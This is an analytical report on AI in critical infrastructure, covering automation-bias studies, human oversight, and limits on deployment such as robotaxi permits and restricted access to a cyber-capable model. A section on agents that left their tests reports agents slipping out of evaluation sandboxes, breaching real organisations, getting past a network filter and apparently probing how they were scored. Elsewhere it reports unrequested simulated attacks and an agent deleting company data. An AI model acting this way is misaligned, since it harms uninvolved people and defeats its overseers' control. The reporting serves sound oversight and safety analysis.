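Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. It can lead people to accept wrong advice or to overlook a problem because the machine gave no warning. To measure the first kind of error, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) uses a method from an earlier review, counting how often wrong advice overturns a judgement that was right at first.

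*Augmentation or erosion?* reviews a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues in which wrong AI suggestions sharply reduced radiologists' accuracy. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. If detection in the capacity example fell from 90% to 45%, between five and six harmful decisions would go undetected at the original scale instead of one. The study may overstate the danger in real clinics, because the researchers simulated the product and chose the error rate themselves.

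Language models can have a similar influence, though the measured effect is smaller. The trial in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* randomly divided 44 physicians in Pakistan into two groups in summer 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, and about 70% of participants chose to do so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For one group, the recommendations in three cases contained deliberate errors.

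The physicians with flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. Their leading diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5%. If they did as well as the other group on the three cases without errors, they were right in about 62% of the cases with errors. Many of them therefore reached the correct diagnosis despite the bad advice, although some had probably not read it. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether flawed advice was worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals that did measure unaided accuracy. Correct advice helped greatly, but wrong advice made the professionals less accurate than they were unaided.

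The evidence from public administration is more mixed. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on hiring and lending with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times. Some had no AI, some had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and others had a "generic" AI that favoured men and Germans. Those with the generic AI were warned that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. The professionals followed the fair and generic AIs equally often, in 55% of cases.

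That figure is weak evidence of blind obedience, because someone choosing at random between two applicants would agree with the AI half the time. More importantly, the warning did not make people more sceptical of the biased system. Their pay also depended on how well their chosen applicants performed, which gave them a reason to put accuracy ahead of fairness.

Child welfare staff in Douglas County, Colorado, tended to disregard a tool that scored a child's risk of removal from home from 1 to 20. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed transcripts of meetings about 207 reports of suspected abuse or neglect. Staff saw the score for a randomly chosen subset of the reports. They paid attention to very high and very low scores but discounted those that conflicted with their own view, because the tool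 lacked context and relied heavily on past records. They changed a decision in response to a high score only twice. Relying on their own judgment protects families when a score is wrong, but it also means that staff disregard accurate scores.

These results differ partly because checking is easier in some jobs than in others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. Results also depend on who does the checking. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The evidence for it was weaker or absent when experts did tasks from their own work, perhaps because paid online volunteers have little reason to check carefully. But expertise doesn't always prevent automation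 bias, since the radiologists were also experts doing a familiar task.

Training has uncertain effects too. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes an experiment in which 236 cadets at the US Military Academy identified a target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then reconsider. The cadets showed less automation bias than 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Kahn and colleagues think military education and exposure to AI helped, but acknowledge they cannot prove it. Flawed advice still misled the physicians in Pakistan, who also had training.

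People can become less watchful when an AI system is more accurate. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems of varying accuracy. If a system makes half as many errors but its reviewers miss twice the share of them, just as many get through. The more accurate system would still reduce harm if the share they missed rose by less.

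### When people catch a failure, and when they cause one

Well-documented cases of people catching a serious AI failure are rare, partly because near misses usually go unreported. The best-known example involves older automation. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false and reported it as such. He knew the system was new and reasoned that a real attack would involve many more missiles. He had minutes rather than seconds to decide, some knowledge that did not come from the system, and a recognised role in judging the alarm.

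Human overrides can also do great harm. According to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system on the US warship Vincennes correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner in 1988, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and shot the plane down. A measure of oversight should therefore count the good decisions people overturn as well as the errors they catch.

### Does oversight mainly shift blame?

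Critics argue that human oversight often does more to assign blame than to prevent harm. Manheim and Homewood cite a warning that a human in the loop can become an "empty procedural shell". The Uber crash supports this criticism. Uber relied on one person to compensate for software that could not handle a predictable hazard. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, although it also faulted Uber's safety management.

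People can also shift blame onto an algorithm by following it. *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (Arni and Körtner, 2026) describes research on bail in which judges followed an algorithm's recommendations because this shielded them from blame if a defendant reoffended. The same incentive may lead officials to endorse automated welfare decisions.

Arni and Körtner's own experiment suggests that fear of blame can distort even a purely advisory system. In 2013 and 2014, an algorithm in the Swiss canton of Fribourg predicted how long 3,183 job seekers would stay unemployed. Their 86 caseworkers saw the prediction for a randomly chosen half. The employment service wanted them to give more help to people at risk of long unemployment, but they gave more to those who were likely to find work quickly. Arni and Körtner think this is because a caseworker looks worse when someone with a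 favourable prediction fails to find a job. This fits the data, but they inferred the motive from a model.

Defenders of oversight can reply that these failures come from poor design, and that better design measurably helps. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT, which was wrong in three. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic light that rated its advice on each case. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The traffic light averaged ratings from three other language models, so it would be less useful if they all made the same mistake as ChatGPT.

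A simpler way to make people rely less on AI is to have them decide before they see its recommendation, according to research that *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises. Explanations are less dependable because they reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easier than working it out alone, but can otherwise increase it.

The reply is convincing for work like diagnosis, where reviewers have several minutes for each case and can consult other sources. It is weaker for control rooms, because the trials in medicine and public administration did not reproduce a control room's alarms, time pressure or physical equipment. Grid companies could gather better evidence by planting known errors in simulator exercises and counting both the errors that operators catch and the good actions they block. Manheim and Homewood would require the developer or user of an AI system to show that its supervision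 is adequate for each risk, and they do not accept a human in the loop alone as proof. When harm happens faster than anyone can understand it, live supervision cannot be shown to be adequate, so the operator has to limit in advance what the AI can do.

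## How restricted deployment limits harm

Restricted deployment sets limits in advance, so it still works when nobody notices a fault. Thapa and colleagues describe the aim as a smaller "consequence radius". The system may still go wrong, but the limits restrict how far the harm can spread.

### Five kinds of limit

Different limits act on different parts of the rough formula for severity.

| Limit on | Example | What it caps |
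|---|---|---|
| Role | A grid assistant can recommend switching but cannot operate a breaker | How quickly an error turns into harm |
| Place | A robotaxi stays off freeways | The people exposed and the harm to each |
| Users | Only vetted security staff can use a model's full cyber capabilities | How many people can misuse the system |
| Permissions | A coding agent can read a database but not delete it | The worst single action |
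| Connections | A power plant sends data to an AI system that cannot send anything back | How many other systems a fault can reach |

Limits on permissions matter most when the harm would be irreversible. If the token at PocketOS had worked only for web domains, the agent could not have deleted the company's data.

A limit is also stronger if the AI has no part in enforcing it. Sharma and Pursiainen note that the EU's AI Act calls for built-in constraints that a high-risk system cannot override, where relevant. They also cite a technical report from the standards body ISO that covers non-AI safety functions for AI-controlled equipment. For example, a relay can cut the power to an overheating pump whether or not the AI running the pump has detected the heat.

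### Robotaxi permits and Cruise's withdrawal

Robotaxi developers define the roads, speeds and weather in which their cars may drive. In California, they also need permits from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles and Public Utilities Commission, so a regulator can shrink or close a service.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) first limited and then suspended the driverless operations of Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. In August 2023, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine in San Francisco, the DMV had the company halve its fleet there. On 2 October, a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, stating that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information.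 Two days later, Cruise stopped its driverless service across the country. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024.

The smaller fleet made such a collision less likely, but it did not reduce the harm to the woman under the car, who was inside the permitted area. Withdrawing the cars prevented a repeat, but for the 22 days before that, other cars could have made the same mistake. The withdrawal caused the public little disruption because Cruise's passengers had other ways to travel.

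### Waymo in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly one-third of San Francisco, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had hundreds of cars on the streets, all within their normal operating area. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes asks remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to a Waymo statement quoted in eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps*. But so many cars asked for confirmation at once that staff fell behind, leaving cars waiting in the road.

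*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) has the most detailed figures. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars in the outage area made 1,593 stops of more than two minutes, or almost two per car. In 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on without anyone having to retrieve it. The other 64 or so needed manual retrieval, which is consistent with the figure of "at least 63" in the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's summary of a public hearing in March 2026.

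A few of the stoppages had serious effects. One car held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Waymo cars also obstructed seven public transport vehicles, delaying one by 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders and spent two hours and 36 minutes on them, mostly on hold. The SFMTA acknowledges that it cannot fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout in its records, and that most of the extra emergency calls that day were unrelated to robotaxis. It also believes that its staff recorded only some of the obstructions because they had more urgent work.

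Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 p.m., more than three and a half hours after the first fire crew set out for the substation. Its cars were still on the streets when reports to the city peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., while the company was directing them to pull over and bringing them back to depots "in waves", Smart Cities Dive reports.

Limits on place did not prevent the disruption because the cars all depended on the same remote staff. The number of cars that get stuck then depends on how many there are for each member of staff:

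minutes stopped per request = (cars ÷ answers per minute) − minutes of driving between requests

The formula applies when the staff cannot keep up. Suppose a company has 800 cars and 40 remote staff, who together can answer 20 requests a minute. On an ordinary day, each car asks for help once every two hours of driving. That makes fewer than seven requests a minute, so hardly any car waits. In a blackout, each car asks once every 20 minutes of driving. The staff can reach each car only once every 40 minutes, so each car drives for 20 minutes and then waits for 20, and half the fleet is stopped at any moment.

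If the company doubles its fleet to 1,600 without hiring more staff, each car gets an answer every 80 minutes and spends 60 of those minutes stopped. The number of stopped cars triples, from 400 to 1,200.

These numbers are invented, and outsiders cannot easily find the real ones. At the March hearing, Waymo apologised for the disruption but declined to disclose how many remote staff it has for each car, how long its cars had blocked traffic, or when it would have more capacity, according to the SFCTA. The company has changed its driving software so that cars cross dark junctions more decisively. If that cut requests to one per car per hour, the 800 cars in the example would make about 13 requests a minute, and the staff could keep up. But fewer requests also mean fewer human checks, so the change relieves the staff by loosening a limit on what the cars do on their own.

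In August 2026, the Public Utilities Commission allowed Waymo to expand to the rest of the Bay Area, Sacramento and Southern California from Los Angeles to the Mexican border (Maxwell, 2026, *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area*). Waymo said it would expand gradually. In February, the SFMTA had asked the commission to require emergency plans that scale with fleet size, and to have companies test them in exercises with the city. A blackout tests such plans less severely than an earthquake, flood or fire would. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raises the possibility of hundreds of robotaxis freezing after such a disaster, when the mobile networks that connect them to remote staff may also be down.

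### Freeways and storms

The faster a vehicle travels, the more valuable it is to restrict where it can operate. In KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026), Andrew Hawkins, transportation editor of The Verge, explains that freeways leave less margin for error and that communication delays make help from remote staff less useful there. A car at 70 miles per hour covers about 63 metres in two seconds, compared with 22 metres at 25 miles per hour, and carries nearly eight times as much energy into a collision.

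Waymo has twice had to take its cars off freeways. It began carrying passengers on California freeways in November 2025, paused in May 2026 after cars drove into construction zones, recalled about 3,800 vehicles in June to update their software, and resumed in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. On 11 November, the DMV barred the company's driverless cars from every freeway in the state after three entered an active construction closure on one freeway and another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that these incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo had taken corrective action. Waymo says the construction zone encounters involved no injuries or collisions. It also stopped freeway rides in its other markets.

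A rule that keeps cars out of construction zones works only if the car's perception system recognises the zone. A ban on all freeway driving is cruder but more reliable, since the company can enforce it with a map.

Bad weather poses a similar problem, and Waymo has dealt with it by relying on the forecast. Several of its cars stalled in heavy rain in San Francisco in November 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) reports that the company suspended its Bay Area service from 4 a.m. the following Monday, with more storms on the way. Staff made that decision before any car had to estimate the depth of a flooded road.

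### The restricted release of GPT-6 Astra

Developers can restrict software similarly, by limiting who may use a model and which requests it will fulfil. OpenAI did both with GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. On 1 September 2026, Astra became the first model OpenAI classed as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. Two days later, OpenAI began releasing a version that refuses advanced cyber requests, first to selected organisations and then to paying ChatGPT users.

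Suppose one user in 10,000 wants to misuse a model and makes 100 attempts, and a filter stops 99% of them. Ten million users would include 1,000 attackers, who would make 100,000 attempts, and 1,000 of those would get past the filter. If the company instead gave only 1,000 people access, with no filter, it could expect 0.1 attackers and 10 attempts on average. Vetting those people should reduce the numbers further. Limiting users therefore greatly reduces the number of attacks, but it does not make an attack by a trusted insider any less severe.

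The filters still matter because misuse is only part of the danger. The UK's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Astra in a simulated network with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3% of runs. These results suggest that the filters have more such attacks to block with Astra than with Sol, though the test did not measure how well the filters work. A vetted user with honest intentions could still face this risk if OpenAI gave her access with fewer filters.

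### Principles for AI in industrial plant

Operational technology means the computers that monitor and run physical equipment, such as pumps, turbines and signals. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies from the United States and six other countries published advice on using AI there. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) asks operators to follow four principles:

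- Understand the risks of AI, and train staff to check its output and to work without it.
- Use AI only where it suits the task better than established technology.
- Assign responsibility for the system, and test it away from live equipment first.
- Build in human oversight and ways to fail safely.

CISA recommends that operators limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop. It warns that when AI influences control directly, problems can escalate before anyone notices. Large language models can invent plausible but false information, and CISA says they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". Its guidance describes them as typically working in business networks, on data exported from the plant, while simpler predictive models work closer to the equipment.

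The agencies prefer designs in which the plant sends data out and the AI system has no standing access back in, so that a faulty or hijacked model cannot directly operate a valve. However, a person can still act on the model's bad advice. In the earlier example of the grid assistant, a one-way link would stop the assistant from opening the breaker itself, but it would not stop the operator from following the assistant's recommendation.

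CISA also advises operators to set performance thresholds below which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control, which would shorten a failure.

The principles are voluntary and draw on engineering judgement rather than trials comparing plants with and without them. The agencies also acknowledge that current international AI standards mostly concern office and business systems. Operators who want to follow the advice must therefore work out much of the detail themselves, including how poorly an AI system must perform before the plant should stop using it.

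### AI agents that left their tests

Developers test agents' hacking skills in environments that are meant to be closed, so agents can attack practice targets without harming anyone. In 2026, the boundaries of several of these environments failed.

The largest known case involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI assumed that its agents were isolated during a cyber evaluation, but they could reach one another and the outside world. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation scored them.

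The attack, a break-in at a real company, lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible, according to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The attack had ended a week earlier, so OpenAI's discovery did not shorten it. OpenAI then contained the agents and later paused part of its model training for two weeks.

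At Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, the boundary failed because of mistakes in setting up the tests. On 30 July, the company disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during evaluations dating back to April, though it may have learned of some breaches sooner. One model's malicious software package ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September it disclosed a fourth incident.

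OpenAI's agents also probed US government sites over the summer, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). Probing that disrupts and exposes nothing is a near miss rather than an incident. In a separate case on 20 September, an agent got past a network filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot, and OpenAI stopped that training run. By 25 September, the company had announced that it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved software tools until it was confident it had better safeguards.

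In these tests, the developers relied heavily on limiting the agents' connections. The agents had a control role and considerable skill, and the developers expected them to carry out attacks. Once the boundary was open, a mistake that would have been harmless in a closed environment affected people who had not agreed to take part. The developers learned of some breaches late because they assumed the boundary was holding and did not watch closely enough for signs that it had failed.

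An infrastructure operator could make the same mistake by assuming that an AI system has no route to the operator's equipment. Regularly sending harmless test traffic out of the AI system's environment would reveal some open routes before an agent found them.

### Why limits loosen

Limits cost money and make the service less convenient every day, while the harm they prevent is rare and hard to see. A robotaxi that can't use freeways takes longer on some routes and competes less well with Uber and Lyft. Waymo can also cite its safety record to argue for expansion. A Los Angeles Times analysis of federal data found that the vast majority of incidents involving Waymo's cars caused no injuries. That is a fair argument for more service on similar streets, but a weaker one for faster roads or larger fleets, because Waymo built much of that record under the limits it wants to relax.

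Regulators can lose influence over companies as they grant them permits. The San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (SFMTA) has found that robotaxi companies cooperate best with local agencies while a permit decision is pending. A city that wants better emergency plans therefore has the most leverage before an expansion is approved.

Broad access is also easier to set up than narrow access. At Amazon Web Services and PocketOS, nobody had to decide that an agent should be able to delete important systems, because its existing access allowed it.

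Other limits on deployment weaken without the operator's knowledge. Staff may connect an outside model to the plant's work by using unapproved AI tools, and vendors can do the same through their products. CISA reports that some industrial devices now have built-in AI that may need an internet connection to work. It advises operators to have vendors disclose such features and to insist on being able to switch them off.

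Developers have reasons to widen access. OpenAI plans to give more users less restrictive cyber safeguards through a programme called Daybreak. The usual argument is that network defenders need to find weaknesses before attackers do, and a model that refuses to discuss attacks is of little use to them. Wider access does help defenders, but each new group of users also adds people who could misuse the model or lose control of it.

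Competition can weaken a developer's formal commitments. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026, it replaced that pledge with a policy of pausing only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The argument for the change is that a pause by one company does little for safety if a rival close behind builds the same capabilities with less care. One objection is that the leading companies are often close together, so the condition for a pause may seldom be met, and each company can cite the others as a reason to continue.

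Anthropic still paused some of its work under the new policy, but only after the summer's breaches had done harm. In September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Neither company can bring about industry coordination or global cooperation alone.

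## What AI now does in power, water, transport, health and finance

In most critical infrastructure, AI advises people while older kinds of software operate the equipment. The main exception is finance, where banks let AI block payments and approve loans without human approval, and robotaxis are another.

Automatic control is much older than modern AI. A relay that trips an overloaded line and a program that adds chlorine in proportion to water flow both follow fixed rules and learn nothing. Machine learning, in which software finds patterns in past data, also has a long history in these sectors. Kroposki (2025), in *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations*, notes that energy systems have used AI for decades but that large language models are new. Surveys often count all kinds of AI together, so a company with a 20-year-old demand-forecasting model and one with an AI agent in its control room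 can both truthfully report that they use AI.

### Electricity grids

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) manages power from about 1,250 generating units for more than 27 million customers. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) lists two current uses of machine learning. One tool forecasts how full batteries will be and how much power large flexible customers will draw, and the other flags abnormal market prices. In Britain, the National Energy System Operator uses machine-learning forecasts of solar output from Open Climate Fix, a non-profit group.

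None of these tools operates a generator. Conventional software adjusts power stations every few seconds to keep the grid's frequency steady, and another program recalculates the cheapest safe mix of generation about every five minutes. Certified operators supervise both programs and can override them. But a forecast can feed directly into this software without anyone approving each number, so it may influence the grid more than the label "advisory" implies.

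If a short-term forecast is wrong, the next five-minute calculation corrects much of the error because it starts from measured demand. If a new forecast doesn't arrive, operators can use the previous one for an hour. Errors in day-ahead forecasts are more dangerous because some power stations need hours to start. During the Texas cold spell of February 2021, demand peaked at 69 gigawatts, according to Kroposki, compared with a forecast of 67 for an extreme winter. Reserves can often cover a 3% gap, but millions of Texans lost power because many generators also failed in the cold.

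AI has more direct control at the edges of the grid. Tesla's Autobidder software trades the output of large batteries and decides when they charge. Other systems adjust the heating in commercial buildings. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* describes a model of a very cold week in Europe in which these heating controls more than doubled energy reserves and cut average costs by about 10%. Building managers can override the controls, and a large building loses little heat in an hour.

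RAND also ran thousands of grid simulations in which it gradually gave AI to more grid operators. Overall performance began to decline because operators without AI struggled to respond to the unexpected actions of those who had it. The evidence so far comes only from simulations, but if real grids behave the same way, partial adoption could cause problems even when each AI system works well for its owner.

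Language models are at an earlier stage. In 2025, California's grid operator announced a pilot of Genie, a tool that reads reports of equipment outages. The US Department of Energy announced 278 AI research projects in July 2026, including an "agentic grid engine" for local distribution networks, according to POWER magazine's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*. Those awards show what the government wants to develop, but they aren't evidence of what control rooms use.

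Industry surveys can blur the same distinction. In September 2026, National Grid Partners' *2026 Utility Innovation Survey* reported that 78% of innovation leaders at US utilities were "deploying or operationalizing" at least one AI application to manage requests for grid connections. National Grid Partners invests in AI start-ups, and innovation leaders probably know more about new projects than about daily operations. The survey also found that 84% of the utilities take more than a year to move a project from pilot to full rollout, up from 66% in 2024. Many of the reported applications may therefore not yet be in routine use.

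### Nuclear plants

In late 2024, Pacific Gas and Electric began installing a language-model tool called Neutron Enterprise at its Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California. The tool helps staff search technical documents, so it affects the reactor only indirectly. If it returned the wrong document, an employee could waste an hour or plan a repair badly, but would still have to work from the approved procedure. If the tool were unavailable, staff would search more slowly.

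Constellation, the largest US nuclear operator, has used machine learning from Blue Wave AI Labs to predict how fuel will behave in some of its reactors. Engineers use such predictions as advice, mainly to plan fuel loads well in advance, so they have time to compare them with conventional physics calculations. Emergency shutdown systems use fixed limits and do not depend on either the predictions or the calculations.

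US rules have long allowed only licensed operators to manipulate a reactor's controls. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* (2023) sets out a scale of autonomy, from AI that informs human decisions to AI that operates without human intervention. Document search and fuel prediction are near the low end of that scale.

### Water and sewage

Water companies mostly use AI to predict faults and save energy. Wessex Water, in England, uses software from StormHarvester that compares sewer levels with those expected from the rainfall and warns staff of likely blockages. Staff decide whether to send a crew. A false alarm wastes a trip, while a missed blockage can lead to a spill, which was also a risk before the company had the software.

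AI comes closer to controlling equipment in sewage treatment. At Cuxhaven in Germany, a neural network from the equipment maker Xylem calculates how much air to pump to the bacteria that clean the water. Xylem claims this cut the energy used for aeration by about 30%. Some plants let such software change the air supply within fixed limits, while others have an operator approve the changes. Treatment takes many hours, so ordinary oxygen meters would usually reveal an error before much badly treated water left the plant.

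Water utilities also have some time to catch a dosing error before it reaches customers. In 2021, an operator in Oldsmar, Florida, saw the setting for sodium hydroxide, a caustic chemical, jump to more than 100 times its normal level. He changed it back at once. Officials said the water would have taken at least 24 hours to reach customers and that other sensors would have detected the change. They first blamed a hacker, but a former city manager later attributed the event to an employee's mistake. AI was not involved, but a faulty AI dosing model would be subject to the same delay and sensor checks.

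### SMART and air traffic

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, has moved much faster with its new planning tool, Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART). SMART combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing, to predict where traffic will exceed capacity, then suggests different routes or departure times. According to Davis's *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?*, it uses predictive machine learning, not generative AI.

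*FAA expands SMART air traffic tool* (Pope, 2026) explains that a suggestion from SMART passes through several groups of people. Specialists at a SMART centre in Washington review the data and send recommendations to the FAA's national command centre in Virginia. The command centre forwards them to the facilities that manage the affected airspace, where local managers decide whether to act. Controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart. SMART is therefore advisory, and at least two groups of people can stop a bad suggestion before it affects a flight.

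The FAA began limited use of SMART, an AI aviation data tool, around Washington's three main airports on 21 September 2026. At the launch, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy promised to "slow roll" the system, according to FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace*. On 10 November, the FAA announced SMART's expansion to the airspace of all 22 centres that manage high-altitude traffic. It reported that SMART had helped reroute 180 flights, saving each an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel. That is fewer than four flights a day, at airports that together handle well over a thousand takeoffs and landings daily. The averages also cover only the rerouted flights, so they leave out any delay the changes caused to others.

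Lawmakers and officials disagree about whether the FAA tested the tool well enough. In October, more than two dozen lawmakers called for a pause. Their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (2026), cited reports that some frontline staff had heard about the rollout only days in advance or not at all. The controllers' union told NPR that it had not helped design, test or implement the tool, according to WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026). Officials say they tested the system in phases, trained staff and carried out assessments before expanding it. AVweb's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* reports that the lawmakers had also asked about a planned 90-day evaluation, but the FAA expanded the system after 50 days. On 24 November, 24 House Democrats wrote that they still had no substantive evidence of proper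 validation, and asked how air traffic control would keep working if the software failed.

An hour of bad advice from SMART would probably cause delays and longer routes before it endangered anyone, because controllers would still keep aircraft apart. A reroute could also send too much traffic into one area and add to controllers' workload there. The FAA's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* describes the system as a layer that works alongside the agency's other tools, so planners should be able to continue with those tools if SMART went down. AVweb's *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* reports the FAA's statement that SMART played no part in the nationwide ground stop of 13 November and does not feed information directly into air traffic control.

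The FAA's AI air traffic control tool, SMART, may become harder to do without. MeriTalk's *FAA Rolls Out AI-Enabled Air Traffic Control Tool at DC Airports* reports that SMART works as part of a new flow-management system, which the US Department of Transportation calls the technology backbone of the command centre. Air Space Intelligence supplies both SMART and the system under a 12-year contract, and daily use of SMART could make the FAA more dependent on it.

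### Hospitals

In a US government analysis of a national survey, 71% of hospitals reported using predictive AI within their electronic records in 2024, up from 66% in 2023. These models typically estimate which patients are likely to deteriorate or return to hospital. The US Food and Drug Administration's list of authorised AI-enabled medical devices had passed 1,200 by mid-2025, with about three-quarters in radiology. The list does not show how often hospitals use these devices.

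Stroke software from Viz.ai examines brain scans and alerts a specialist if it suspects a blocked artery. Doctors still read every scan and can disregard the alerts. If the software misses a blockage, the patient can still be harmed within the hour, because brain cells die quickly during a stroke and the patient loses the time an early alert would have saved. If the software is down, the hospital reads scans in its usual order.

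Hospitals use models to warn staff of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Wong and colleagues (2021) tested a widely used model from the records company Epic on about 38,000 hospital stays in Michigan. It missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis, despite raising alerts for 18% of all patients. Nurses and doctors could catch many of the cases it missed, but only if they did not assume a patient was safe because there was no alert. Epic has since revised the model.

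A few medical products do more than advise. LumineticsCore examines photographs of the retina for eye disease caused by diabetes and gives a result without a doctor interpreting the image. An eye specialist can correct a false positive after referral, but a patient with a false negative may not see a specialist until her next screening. The disease develops slowly, so an hour's failure hardly matters. Failures are more urgent in automated insulin pumps, which adjust doses every few minutes, mostly with conventional algorithms. The wearer can override the pump, but a serious overdose can become dangerous within an hour.

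The newer language models are mainly used for paperwork. Kaiser Permanente, a large US health provider, has given doctors across its hospitals and clinics software that listens to appointments and drafts the notes. Doctors must check each draft, and would write the notes themselves if the software were unavailable. An error in the notes may have no effect in the first hour but affect treatment weeks later, when another doctor relies on the record.

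### Banks and markets

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed 118 financial firms for *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). Three-quarters used AI. The firms reported some automated decision-making in 55% of their AI uses, but full autonomy in only 2%. Language models and other general-purpose foundation models accounted for 17% of uses. Outside suppliers provided the AI for about a third of all uses.

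The 2% figure understates how much AI decides, because it counts each system once, however many decisions the system makes. A card-fraud model can score millions of payments a day. Mastercard's Decision Intelligence, for instance, scores a payment in a fraction of a second, and the customer's bank then approves or declines it automatically. If a bank handled 10,000 payments a minute and a faulty update made its model wrongly decline an extra 1% of them, the bank would turn away 6,000 good payments in an hour. Staff can reverse a block, but usually only after the customer complains. If the model were unavailable, the bank could use simpler rules and accept more fraud or more false alarms.

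Lenders have used statistical credit scores for decades, and some now leave the whole decision to software. Upstart, a US lending platform, reports that it fully automates more than 90% of its loans. Staff can reconsider a refusal, and an hour's interruption only delays applicants. US law requires lenders to give rejected applicants specific reasons, which makes it risky to use a model that nobody can explain. European data protection law gives people a right to human intervention when software alone makes such a decision.

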